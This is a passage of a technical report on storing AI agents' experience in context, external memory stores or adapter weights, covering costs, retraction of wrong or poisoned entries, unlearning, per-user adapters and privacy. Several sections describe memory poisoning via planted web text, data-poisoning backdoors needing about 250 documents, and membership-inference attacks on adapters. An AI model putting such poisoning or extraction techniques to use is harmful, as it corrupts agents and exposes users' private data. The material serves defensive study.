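$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The team needs about 1,090 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level. A coding task of 8 million tokens costs about 27 cents on Inkling 2 Small with caching, excluding output, so testing each new version costs about 290 dollars. With that expense included, storing experience in the weights becomes cheaper than cached context after around 50,000 calls and cheaper than the external store after around 250,000. Comparing the two versions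 on the same tasks can reduce the number needed, but the automatic block on harmful updates that Xu, Dai and Zhang want can only stop the drops its tests detect.

New notes can cause failures too, so the store also has testing costs. Changes to notes need less testing than updates to the weights, because the search log shows which tasks retrieve a changed note and the team can rerun only those. After an update to the weights, it has to rerun them all. If the team ran the same tests after every change to its notes, the testing costs would cancel out, and weights would become cheaper than the store after about 5,000 calls.

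### Other costs that price lists leave out

Organising a store takes many model calls. *Harness the Memory* ran three well-known memory systems on ten long conversations with 1,986 questions:

| System | Extra model calls | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | 2,739 | 16.3 hours |
| Mem0 | 8,984 | 11.8 hours |
| Zep | 7,624 | 23.1 hours |
| Plain keyword search | 0 | about 10 minutes |

These calls went to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, and a company using a stronger one would pay more. Consolidation into text adds to the cost. A weekly job that rereads thirty sessions, or 3.1 million tokens, costs about 93 cents in input on Inkling 2 Small, roughly ten times the cost of writing the store. *Harness the Memory* surveyed 52 memory systems and found some measure of efficiency reported for 11 and the cost of managing stored memories reported for none. The study measured adapter training in hours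 and most of the other methods in tokens, and it did not convert them into a single cost.

Human review can cost more than all the computing. Suppose a reviewer earns 60 dollars an hour and reads 250 words a minute. Reading the 200,000-token memory, about 150,000 words, would take ten hours and cost 600 dollars. Reading the million tokens of training data made from it would take 50 hours and cost 3,000 dollars. It would be more sensible to review the notes and only a sample of the training data, but the sample might miss an error that the model introduced while writing the questions and answers. Each weekly review of twenty new notes, at a minute per note, would cost 20 dollars, about as much as the training update in the example.

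Users also have to wait. *Harness the Memory* found that, with histories of 262,000 tokens, only the simplest indexes returned answers in under ten seconds.

### Which place is cheapest

The cheapest place depends first on the size of the memory. With a 90% caching discount, a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, so retrieving 4,000 new tokens on every call costs as much as rereading 40,000 cached ones. In that case, a notes file under 40,000 tokens is cheapest in the context, as long as the agent calls the model often enough to keep the cache alive. A larger memory is also cheapest in the context if the agent needs it for only a few calls before the memory changes, up to about six in the worked example.

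For larger memories that are used more often, an external store is cheapest from the seventh call to about the 17,400th if every call needs a new search. The range extends much further if the notes stay in the context for a whole session. A store also suits experience that changes weekly or belongs to one person, since rewriting an entry costs almost nothing. These advantages shrink if the company pays for each search, uses an elaborate system to organise the notes or has people check every entry.

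Storing experience in weights is cheapest when many calls need the same stable experience, such as when ten thousand people use a memory that changes every few months. This holds only if the provider charges little or nothing extra for tuned models and the total saving covers the cost of testing thoroughly enough to catch a harmful update.

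## Removing wrong or poisoned experience

Correcting one note costs almost nothing, but by the time anyone notices that the test folder matters, the false lesson has probably spread beyond its note. Suppose the agent wrote it down in session nine, just after the network fault. By session thirty it could sit in five places:

- the original entry in the store;
- a release guide that a weekly consolidation job wrote from this entry and others;
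- the trajectories of four later releases, in which the agent followed the guide and skipped the folder;
- an adapter that the company trained on those trajectories, because all four releases had gone through;
- a release script without the folder's tests, which the agent saved in the company's code repository.

Deleting the original entry leaves the other four.

### What counts as removal

Retraction is complete when the agent behaves as if it had never had the entry. Write $A(H)$ for the agent that a history $H$ produces, $e$ for the entry and $U$ for the removal procedure. Then $U$ succeeds if, for every request $x$,

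$$p\big(y \mid x,\, U(A(H), e)\big) = p\big(y \mid x,\, A(H \setminus e)\big).$$

An agent that never learned the lesson exists only in an experiment. Without the lesson, the coding agent would have run the tests in those four releases, and might have found bugs and learned from them. Erasing everything the lesson influenced removes the agent's experience of those releases, but doesn't give it the experience it would have gained by running the tests.

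In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret, let the program summarise the agent's records, and then deleted the record containing the secret. A twin agent went through the same steps with a neutral message instead. When asked directly for the secret, the exposed agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, gave it exactly in 68% of 200 cases and in 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar templates, while the twin never gave it. The rates are high partly because the benchmark's summaries copy the records word for word.

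A second experiment left no complete copy of a code in the store, but three separate entries held its parts and a public rule specified how to join them. Three small models rebuilt the whole code in 62–99% of cases. So a search of the store for deleted text can find nothing even when the agent can still reconstruct what the text contained.

For the test folder, the company would run the repaired agent and a clean one on the same releases and count how often each skips the tests. If the clean agent skips them 2% of the time for other reasons and the repaired one 8%, each agent would need to handle about 200 releases, by the sample-size formula from the discussion of testing costs. The company should also read the raw output. In some of Saleh and colleagues' runs, two models scored zero because their answers didn't match the format the scoring program expected, although about three quarters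 of the replies contained the secret.

### Clearing the context

If the lesson exists only in the current session, the program can drop the text and start again. Waiting for the text to scroll out of the context window is less reliable. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gave a model only the last five messages of a conversation that had opened with the user's home city. By the eighth message the first was out of the window, but the model still knew the city because one of its own replies, the fourth message, had mentioned it and was still in the window.

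Deleting one line from the middle of a session has the same weakness, because everything the model wrote after reading that line stays in the context. The safe choice is to return to the point just before the line and redo the rest.

A restart doesn't remove what the agent has already saved or sent elsewhere, so someone should list the notes, files and messages the session produced before clearing the context. That list includes the release script, which no memory system will remove because it is part of the company's code.

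### Deleting and rolling back entries

Deleting information from an AI product can remove less than the user expects. Ohrimenko asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, and it came up again in the next exchange. Copilot removed the fact from its saved memories but not from the chat history, so it used the fact again. In Gemini, deleting every prompt that named the user's city left replies from which the city could be inferred. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Ohrimenko reported them to the companies.

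In *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), Zhao, Dai and colleagues deleted or corrected items in the memories of tool-using agents, or made them outdated, then counted how many of the affected items the agents could still use. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of them usable.

Some deployed stores at least keep a history of changes. Anthropic's *使用代理记忆*, the Chinese edition of its guide to memory for the agents it hosts, describes a feature then in research preview. Every change to a memory creates an immutable version that records the operation, the time and who made the change. Developers can filter versions by memory, session or date, and restore an earlier one. A "redact" operation wipes the content of an old version, for example when it holds a leaked password, but keeps the record of who made the change and when.

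To clean up the test-folder lesson, the company would check the entry's version history, see that session nine created it, and list everything else that session wrote. The history doesn't link the entry to the release guide, which a later job wrote after reading the entry. But Anthropic logs each time an agent reads a memory, so the company could find the sessions that read the entry and check what they wrote.

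Rolling back the whole store is simpler but wasteful. If the agent saves three notes per session, rolling back from the end of session 30 to the end of session 8 discards 66 notes to remove one.

Replacing the entry is often better than deleting it. After a deletion, the agent may hit another network fault and write the same false lesson again. A replacement such as "these tests once timed out because of the network; run them" prevents this. Replacement goes beyond retraction as defined above, because the agent ends up knowing more than if it had never had the entry.

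### Tracing what the entry produced

A thorough clean-up needs provenance records that also show which entries went into which others. Under Ohrimenko's strict rule, a message is tainted if the deleted text was in the context when the model wrote it, or if any tainted message was. The program records these links as it builds the context. When it receives a deletion request, it follows the links forward and removes everything it reaches. Saleh and colleagues applied a similar rule to their summaries. They retired each summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilt it from the remaining records. No model recovered a secret after that, but the benchmark's provenance records were complete, and real ones rarely are.

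The strict rule can erase a great deal. If the program always puts the previous exchange into the next context, every message taints all later ones. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured the effect on long conversations that a language model had condensed into summaries and facts. If a memory depends on $f$ messages and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, the memory is lost with probability

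$$1-(1-p)^f.$$

When a model wrote memories from a whole session plus earlier summaries, each memory depended on an average of about 180 messages ($f \approx 180$), and deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories. When the same model wrote facts from four messages at a time, $f$ fell to 3.8 and the same deletion rate erased 3.8% of the memories.

Much of the loss can be recovered. After a 1% deletion, the whole-session agent's score on questions whose evidence had survived fell from 27.8 to 13.8. It returned to 27.9 when the model rewrote the lost summaries from the remaining messages, which took one model call per affected session.

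Ameur and colleagues tried a looser rule, which would erase less because it counts only the three context items most similar to a new memory as its sources. They had planted 71 secrets in the conversations. After deletion under this rule, the topics of 13 were still readable, while nothing was readable under the strict rule. After ordinary deletion, someone with all the files could recover 70 of the 71, because databases keep deleted rows for a while. In one version of Mem0, the delete operation copied the old text into a history table.

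Their remedy is to encrypt each memory with a key that depends on the keys of its sources. Destroying a source's key makes every memory derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups. This is useful even to a company that is removing a false lesson and has no attacker to worry about, because restoring an old backup could otherwise bring the lesson back.

Removing everything affected by a wrong or poisoned item depends on complete provenance records. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the provenance links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use. With 5% of the links missing, the share was 61.8%. Those figures are close to the expected values if a typical item depended on about 19 links and losing any one of them left the item in use, since $1-0.99^{19} \approx 17\%$ and $1-0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$. *Always-On Agents* adds that a system that consolidates by lossy summarising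 may have destroyed its provenance records before anyone asks for a deletion.

Provenance also has to be kept when memory moves between systems. According to *MemShift* (2026), portable memory formats carry it, but none records which version of a definition an entry relied on. If the company decides that a release with skipped tests no longer counts as "passed", nothing in the old notes that call such releases "passed" shows that they need recomputing.

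The order of the repair steps also matters. Zhao and colleagues first withdraw every affected item, then rebuild what they can from valid sources, and check each result before returning it to use. Skipping the withdrawal cut the repair time by about half, but the agent could use every affected item during the repair. In one benchmark, their method rebuilt 22.4% of the repairable items after a deletion and 45.1% after a correction, when a corrected source was available to rebuild from. This is another reason to replace the test-folder note instead of deleting it. In the second benchmark, where most items needed the deleted source, the method rebuilt only 5.1% after a deletion.

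An agent can also write deleted information back into a cleaned store. In one group of tests in *AfterDeleteBench*, Qwen reconstructed 76 secrets. When the program let it save them, it repeated all 76 in a fresh session, compared with 64 when nothing was saved. A filter that rejected the exact text kept the secrets from being saved, but it would not stop the coding agent from saving its lesson in other words, such as "the slow tests are optional".

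### Taking a lesson out of the weights

Detaching the adapter is the cleanest option, but the company also loses the adapter's good lessons. Detaching one adapter is not enough if the bad lesson has reached others. For example, if the company trains a new adapter every week and stacks each on the last, the later ones learned from an agent that was already skipping tests, so the company has to detach those too.

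The alternative is to return to a checkpoint from before the lesson and retrain without the bad data. This is too expensive for a base model, which is largely why unlearning research exists, but it is cheap for an adapter trained on one agent's experience. If the bad data entered in round four of twelve, the company has to repeat nine rounds. At the prices in the earlier example, preparation and training would cost about 55 dollars and a small test another 15.

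Choosing what to leave out is harder. Every release after session nine contains useful experience along with the omission. The company could keep those trajectories and set $m_t = 0$ in the supervised loss for the steps where the agent skipped the folder. But the remaining steps still show the agent continuing without the tests, so the model may learn to skip them anyway. Rerunning the releases with the tests included gives better data, if the company can afford it.

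#### Editing one fact

Knowledge editing changes a particular fact directly. ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats a layer of the network as a memory that turns a key vector $k$ into a value vector $Wk$. To give the key $k^*$ a new value $v^*$, it sets

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ gives $v^*$, as intended. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that appear in ordinary text and reduces the change in directions the model uses often. The edit still partly changes the output for keys similar to $k^*$. A later method, MEMIT, edits thousands of facts.

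This method would suit the staging address, which has a clear subject and new value. The test-folder lesson is a habit that shows up in commands, so after an edit the model could say the tests are required but still leave them out of its commands.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) points out another difference, which is that an editor has to specify what replaces the old content, whereas unlearning leaves this open. Its method protects retained knowledge with a technique from editing, allowing only changes that don't affect that knowledge. In the two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting, any change in the direction $(1,-1)$ leaves the answer to the old task the same. Adding $2 \times (1,-1)$ to the original weights gives $(3,-1)$, the same solution that replay gave. With two weights, protecting one task leaves a single free direction. A real layer has thousands of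 directions, but it also has far more to protect.

#### Unlearning

One family of unlearning methods for language models, known as gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. These methods raise the model's loss on the unwanted data while holding it down on the data to keep:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ has no upper limit, so training may keep damaging the model long after it has forgotten the target. Negative preference optimisation, a later method, makes the updates smaller as the unwanted answer becomes unlikely.

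Zhao and colleagues compared retraining with seven unlearning methods on an adapter for tool use. The table shows four of the eight results. Suppression measures how far the adapter had stopped reproducing the withdrawn material, and computing time is relative to the fastest method.

| Repair | Suppression | Other abilities kept | Passed validation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | 91.8% | 96.2% | 92.5% | 8.4 |
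| BLUR | 88.2% | 91.9% | 82.1% | 3.7 |
| LUNE | 86.4% | 93.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| RMU | 78.9% | 91.1% | 71.6% | 1.5 |

Even retraining reaches only 91.8%, presumably because the base model or the remaining data supports some of the same behaviour. By the definition of retraction, that score is therefore the target, and the best unlearning methods came within about four to six points of it. Unlearning saves seven eighths of the computing, but retraining a small adapter takes so little that the saving may not justify the lower quality.

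Scores like these can also overstate how much a model has forgotten. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) cites work in which the model stopped answering one form of a question but still answered an equivalent one. Similarly, an agent might deny that the tests are optional but still skip them when someone asks for "a quick release". The paper also cites work in which unlearning damaged related knowledge.

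Further training can also bring unlearned material back. Deeb and Roger, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), unlearned a set of facts and then fine-tuned the model on some of them. On the remaining facts, which could not be guessed from those used in fine-tuning, the model regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning. This suggests that the methods of the time had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

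That figure is for facts from a model's original training. Deeb and Roger's results suggested that facts added by later fine-tuning, as an agent's lessons are, may be easier to remove. But an agent that trains every week gets the sort of further training that can restore removed lessons, especially if last month's release logs are still in the data.

#### Models that edit other models

In November 2026 Takehi and colleagues described in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, how a leading model, GPT-6 Astra, changed another model's weights by writing numbers directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that these edits, to 131,072 of the 0.8 billion weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

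The edit was useful, but probably in a narrow way. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes such edits as removing a failure and uncovering skills the model already had. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) obtained a similar gain, from 15% to 40–45%, by using plain gradient descent on 50 of the model's own answers and changing as few as 140 weights. This edit stopped the small model from getting stuck in loops while reasoning. Astra's edit scored five or six points higher when the model could write 32,000 tokens, but did much worse below 16,000.

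Stopping a loop is more like removing a bad habit than teaching a fact, so the work is relevant to retraction. But loops appear in almost any test, so an editor can try changes until the score rises. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that an edit found by search may involve no understanding of the weights. A lesson about one folder shows up only during releases, so a search would get much less feedback. Text also seems easier to write than weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), models could write a strategy for small video games as Python code before they could write one as weights.

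### Repairing the store and the weights together

Zhao and colleagues also tested repairing only the weights or only the store, using the tool-use adapter with notes and cached results derived from the same data. When they repaired only the weights, 83.4% of later actions still used withdrawn information because the notes remained. Repairing only the store reduced that figure to zero, but the adapter's suppression score was 12.5%, barely above the 8.7% of an unrepaired adapter. Repairing both gave zero use of withdrawn information and a suppression score of 86.4%.

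In the test folder case, the company would therefore first withdraw the entry and the release guide, detach the adapter, and fix the script. It could then write a corrected note, rebuild the guide from it, and retrain on releases that include the tests. The agent can keep working during retraining because the base model can read the corrected guide.

### How easily each place is contaminated

Once stored, poisoned experience works the same way as an honest mistake, except that an attacker chooses what it contains and tries to get it in. One entry in an external store may be enough to change what the agent does. Xu, Dai and Zhang describe how an outsider can place text written for this purpose where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The effect normally ends with the session, but it can last into later sessions if the agent automatically saves what it reads. For that to happen,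 the program must let untrusted text reach the store, and a later session must retrieve the entry and act on it.

When experience is stored in weights, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model at every size a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, so adding more clean data gave no protection. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is how an agent's experience would enter the weights.

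Defenders of external stores reply that contamination matters less when it can be removed quickly. A company can read, trace and withdraw a bad entry the same day, which nearly restores the agent to its earlier state. It can also make contamination less likely by letting the agent write only to its own store. Anthropic's feature, for example, lets a session attach up to eight stores and make some read-only, so text from a web page can't change company standards kept in a read-only store.

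Those who favour weights can point out that training waits for a batch, so people or programs can screen the data first. Because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant, they are easier to find in a small batch. If 250 of a million documents are bad, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 22% chance of seeing any of them. If 250 of an agent's 10,000 training trajectories are bad, reading only 100 gives a 92% chance. The reviewer still has to recognise a bad trajectory, and one that ends in a successful release looks fine even if a folder of tests is missing.

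A person can also screen a store by approving each note before the agent can use it, but then the agent no longer learns from one session to the next. When a company trains on its agent's logs, a bad note in the store can also poison the weights. A single bad note that the agent reads in every session shapes hundreds of trajectories, and the outcome filter passes those that end well. If the company waits some weeks before training on the logs, it has time to find a bad note while it can still fix the problem by deleting the note and the logs it shaped.

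## Keeping each user's experience separate

A poisoned note does less damage if only one person's agent reads it. Ordinary experience also needs to be kept separate for each user. Marta wants the year first in her dates and her colleagues don't, and none of them should learn what she told the agent about her salary. If the agent's experience is stored as notes, the program can fetch only Marta's entries when she makes a request. For experience stored in weights, the usual proposal is to give each user their own adapter.

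### One adapter per user

The company keeps one frozen base model with weights $\theta_0$ and trains a small adapter $\Delta_u$ on the history $H_u$ of each user $u$. When Marta or a colleague sends a request, the program attaches that person's adapter. If Marta leaves, the company deletes her adapter, which is the cleanest way to retract experience stored in weights. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) called this design One PEFT Per User in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.

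A rank-$r$ adapter on an $m \times n$ matrix has $r(m+n)$ parameters. At rank 16, with 128 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, that is

$$128 \times 16 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) \approx 16.8 \text{ million}.$$

At two bytes per parameter, one adapter takes 34 MB, so adapters for a million users take 34 TB, which fits on a few large disks. Bigger models need bigger adapters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) puts an adapter at about 1% of the model's size. In its example, that is 2 GB per adapter, or 1 TB for 500 adapters. A million of those would take 2,000 TB.

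Training costs more than storage. In the earlier cost example, each tested update cost 21 dollars, so one update for each of a million users would cost 21 million dollars.

### Serving many adapters at once

A processor handles requests from several users together, in a batch. For request $i$ from user $u(i)$, each adapted layer computes

$$y_i = W x_i + B_{u(i)}\,(A_{u(i)}\, x_i).$$

The first term uses the same weights for everyone, so the processor can compute it for the whole batch in one operation. The second term is different for each user, but in the example above it adds only 131,072 multiplications to the first term's 16.8 million, or less than 1%.

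*S-LoRA* (2023) introduced a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single machine, using a shared memory pool and custom processor code for batches that mix requests for different adapters. *LoRA Land* (2024) ran 25 adapters on one GPU, loading each when a request arrived and moving idle ones to ordinary memory or disk. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters* describes mixed batches and hundreds of adapters per cluster as current practice at cloud providers. A service with a million users would need fast access only to the adapters in use, which would take about 340 GB if 10,000 people were active at once.

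Personal adapters reduce the savings from prompt caching. Cached activations depend on the weights that produced them, so the program can't reuse Marta's activations for a colleague, even when both requests begin with the same developer instructions.

### Generating an adapter instead of training it

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, measured about 20 seconds of training per user, or 237 days for a million users on the same hardware. Their alternative, Profile-to-PEFT, uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. The program summarises the user's history, adds a few past items relevant to the request and converts this text into a vector. The hypernetwork uses the vector to produce the matrices $A$ and $B$ for every adapted layer. This takes 0.57 seconds per user, or under seven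 days for a million users. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours, so the method saves time overall after roughly 1,450 users.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, generate an adapter from a document. Their hypernetwork $H_\phi$ reads a document $c$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,\,x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x, c)\;\Big\|\;p_{\theta_0 + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\Big)\Big].$$

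This is context distillation, except that training adjusts $\phi$ over a very large collection of documents instead of fitting one adapter to one document, so a new document needs no training. On the SQuAD reading-comprehension questions, a model with a generated adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got by reading the passage. Generating the adapter took less than a second, while distillation on generated questions took more than 100 seconds and scored lower. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation would outperform their method with hundreds or thousands of questions per document.

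Generators differ mainly in how they process the text. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that Doc-to-LoRA treats each layer independently, while its own system, CLIK, produces the weights for all layers jointly.

*vSFT* (2026) points out that a company can store and edit generated adapters as text and turn them into weights only when needed. If Marta changes her mind about dates, someone edits one line and generates a new adapter. The adapter is then a temporary copy of the lasting memory in the external store.

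### Do personal adapters beat retrieved notes?

Tan, Zeng and colleagues tested their design on Llama-2-7B with the 100 most active users in each of seven tasks. Users' average history ranged from 56 items for tagging movies to 960 for predicting product ratings. The adapter alone beat the unpersonalised model on all seven tasks, but the best of three retrieval settings beat the adapter on five. The strongest systems usually combined an adapter with retrieved items or a written profile.

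The adapter helped most when the user's history did not resemble the current request. In one test, the researchers kept only the 100 history items least similar to the question. On a citation task, accuracy with retrieval fell from 65.9% to 62.6%, lower than the model's accuracy with no history. With the adapter, accuracy stayed at 68.3%.

The 2025 study compared more methods, using Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives average accuracy on classification tasks for randomly chosen users and for users chosen to be unlike those in the training data. It also gives the time per answer for the random group.

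| Method | Random users | Unusual users | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 50.5% | 53.2% | 32 ms |
| Two retrieved items | 50.7% | 53.4% | 45 ms |
| Written profile in the prompt | 56.5% | 56.2% | 67 ms |
| Full history in the prompt | 57.5% | 57.5% | 462 ms |
| Adapter trained for each user | 56.8% | 52.8% | 36 ms |
| Generated adapter | 58.0% | 58.1% | 40 ms |

Generated adapters scored only about half a point higher than the full history in the prompt, so their clearest advantage is speed. Trained adapters did worse than no personalisation for unusual users, though they predicted those users' product ratings better than any other method. It is unclear how much of the generated adapters' gain comes from personalisation. Accuracy for unusual users fell to 53.5% with a shuffled profile, but only to 57.0% with what the paper calls a random user profile.

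*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) reports less favourable results for adapters in a production memory system run by Derehag's company, MidBrain. The system keeps retrieved episodes as text and adds a condensed memory of the user, which Derehag turned into an adapter. On a benchmark of user preferences, Qwen3-4B answered 39.1% of four-option questions correctly with the adapter and 39.0% with the same memory as text. The adapter reduced memory tokens by 14%. On one GPU, it made Qwen 20% slower when serving one user at a time and 66% faster when serving 16. Derehag found little reason to replace text with generated adapters in this setting.

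*Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) cites research that found retrieval to be the most effective way to personalise writing, but raises the concern that retrieval sends private text to the server with the request.

### How much history an adapter needs

*PLUME* (2026) warns that training a full adapter for every user often overfits, because people's histories vary greatly in size and quality. *From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of such an adapter's benefit is specific to its user. The study trained a separate adapter for each of 150 people on the web pages they had visited from their Google searches, using a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The adapters lowered the loss per token by 0.380 on their owners' unseen text and by about 0.273 on other people's. So roughly 70% of the gain was general, and the remaining 0.107 was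 specific to the person. The personal part tended to be larger for people with more text.

The adapters predicted their owners' text better, but they didn't answer questions more as their owners would. On 36 knowledge questions, they didn't raise the share of answers that matched their owners' once the researchers corrected for a bias towards common phrases. When an owner had answered wrongly, the adapter made that wrong answer less likely.

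Generated adapters can work with less of a user's history because the hypernetwork that generates them has already trained on other users' histories. For unusual users, a written summary alone gave 56.2% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for the summary plus retrieved items. Marta's date format doesn't need an adapter because a dozen words in a note can state the whole preference. Adapters suit patterns that run through hundreds of examples and that nobody has put into words, such as a person's writing style.

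### Where experience can cross between users

Marta's experience is isolated if changing anything in her history would leave every colleague's outputs with the same probabilities. In the basic design, the model that serves colleague $v$ has weights

$$\theta_v = \theta_0 + \Delta(H_v),$$

and Marta's history appears nowhere in them. This holds exactly, but only while the design stays this simple.

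**Pooled training.** *PLUME* describes One PEFT Per User as starting with a shared adapter trained on the data of all users. The weights are then

$$\theta_v = \theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{shared}}(H_1, \dots, H_N) + \Delta(H_v),$$

which do depend on Marta's history. Deleting her personal adapter leaves her contribution to the shared one in place. In the original experiments, the pooled data came from people other than the 100 test users, so the test users were isolated from each other but the people in the pool were not isolated from them. A hypernetwork creates the same dependence, since its weights come from the histories of the people it trained on. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes a further variant, Per-Pcs, in which users deliberately share a small fraction of their adapters' parameters.

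**Wrong adapter.** An error in $u(i)$ gives one person another person's adapter. An account identifier can select the right adapter, but sometimes the program has to guess. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter on each of 15 research papers and chose among them by text similarity. The answers were much worse than with the correct adapter, and could be worse than with one adapter trained on all 15 papers. A program would face a similar choice if Marta had separate adapters for work and home, or if three colleagues shared an account. Unlike a wrong note, a wrong adapter leaves no text in the prompt, so the company has to log which adapter it used for each request.

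**Merged adapters.** Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Merger* that keeping an adapter for every document becomes unsustainable as documents accumulate, and they study ways to merge them. They found that generated adapters overlap strongly across documents, whereas fine-tuned adapters are nearly orthogonal, changing the model in almost unrelated directions. This overlap probably makes merged adapters interfere with each other more. When Derehag split one user's condensed memory into several generated adapters and added them together, accuracy fell from 39.1% to 27.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scaling each adapter down by the square root of the number of adapters brought accuracy back up to 38.7%.

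That interference was within one person's memory. If a company merged the adapters of similar users to save space, each user would get a model shaped by the others, and the company would no longer have a separate file to delete when one of them left.

**Faulty access filters.** Many systems keep everyone's notes in one database and rely on a filter to return only the permitted ones. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) requested 164 out-of-scope entries from such a store by their identifiers and received all of them. An agent restricted to its own group could also fetch another group's entry. The code checked that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer but ignored the agent's group and permissions.

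*memorywire* (2026) describes a guard against people who guess identifiers. Every operation that changes an entry must match both the entry's identifier and the agent's, and every failed request returns the same error message, so an attacker can't tell which identifier was wrong. The guard does not separate human operators, who all share one password for the whole review interface.

A company can test its filter by searching for documents the user isn't allowed to see. *Securing the Agent* (2026) sets up three invented departments with 100 documents each, sends 300 queries from users in one department for documents in another, and measures the share of queries that return at least one forbidden passage. Even if none of the 300 did, the true rate could be as high as 1%, since a 1% rate would still produce no leaks about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$). Search queries would also miss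 a fault like the one above, which affected requests by identifier.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) cites research showing that prompt caching can leak prompts between customers even when the software has no bug. Giving each customer a separate adapter keeps them from sharing a cache, if the server labels each cache with its adapter.

### What an adapter reveals about its training data

Anyone who obtains an adapter can attach it to the base model and test whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest test measures how much the adapter lowers the loss on a text $x$:

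$$s(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\,\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}(x;\,\theta_0 + \Delta_u).$$

If the model's loss on most emails in Marta's style drops from 3.0 to 2.4, but its loss on one drops to 1.2, that email was probably in the training data.

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 attacks of this general kind on adapters trained on 8,000 to 10,000 items. It measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random training item than to a random item from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. On medical exam questions, after three passes over the data, the best attack on Llama-2 reached 0.775 with the base model for comparison and 0.689 without it. After ten passes, the best attacks came close to 1.0. A personal adapter trains on far fewer items, which makes overfitting more likely, so it may leak more than these figures suggest.

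Two defences made the attack less reliable without much loss of quality, but neither prevents it. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the adapter during training, lowered the attack's best AUC by up to 0.154. Restricting the adapter to one type of layer lowered it from 0.765 to 0.585 on a news dataset.

These attacks only confirm a guess about a text the attacker already has. Generated adapters can reveal more, because their purpose is to let the model answer questions about a document it can't see. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) uses this property to recover a document's content by attaching the adapter and querying the model with no document in the prompt. A good memory adapter will therefore reveal a lot to anyone who can query the model with it, so an adapter on a company's server needs the same protection as the notes it was made from.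 Tan, Zhang and colleagues note that generating adapters on the user's own device avoids sending the raw history to a server. They warn, however, that someone could reverse-engineer the adapters to infer sensitive information, so the adapters need securing too, especially if a service provider stores them.

### What each design guarantees

| Design | Guaranteed by construction | Only likely |
|---|---|---|
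| Personal adapters on a base model that never trained on users' logs | No colleague's weights depend on Marta's history | The server attaches the right adapter, and nobody copies hers |
| Personal adapters on top of a shared one trained on pooled logs | Her personal adapter affects only requests that load it | The shared adapter doesn't reveal her data |
| Generated adapters | Isolation for people whose histories the hypernetwork didn't train on | The hypernetwork doesn't reveal the people it did train on |
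| A separate store and password for each user | A search of one store can't return another's entries | The program opens the right store |
| One store with an access filter | Nothing | Every way of reading the store applies the filter |
| One model trained on everyone's logs | Nothing | The model doesn't repeat what one user told it |

Even the strongest of these guarantees covers only the agent's memory. If Marta's agent writes her travel plans into a shared project file, a colleague's agent can read them there. Preventing that requires limits on where the agent may write, however its memory is designed.

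## Sharing experience across many copies of one model

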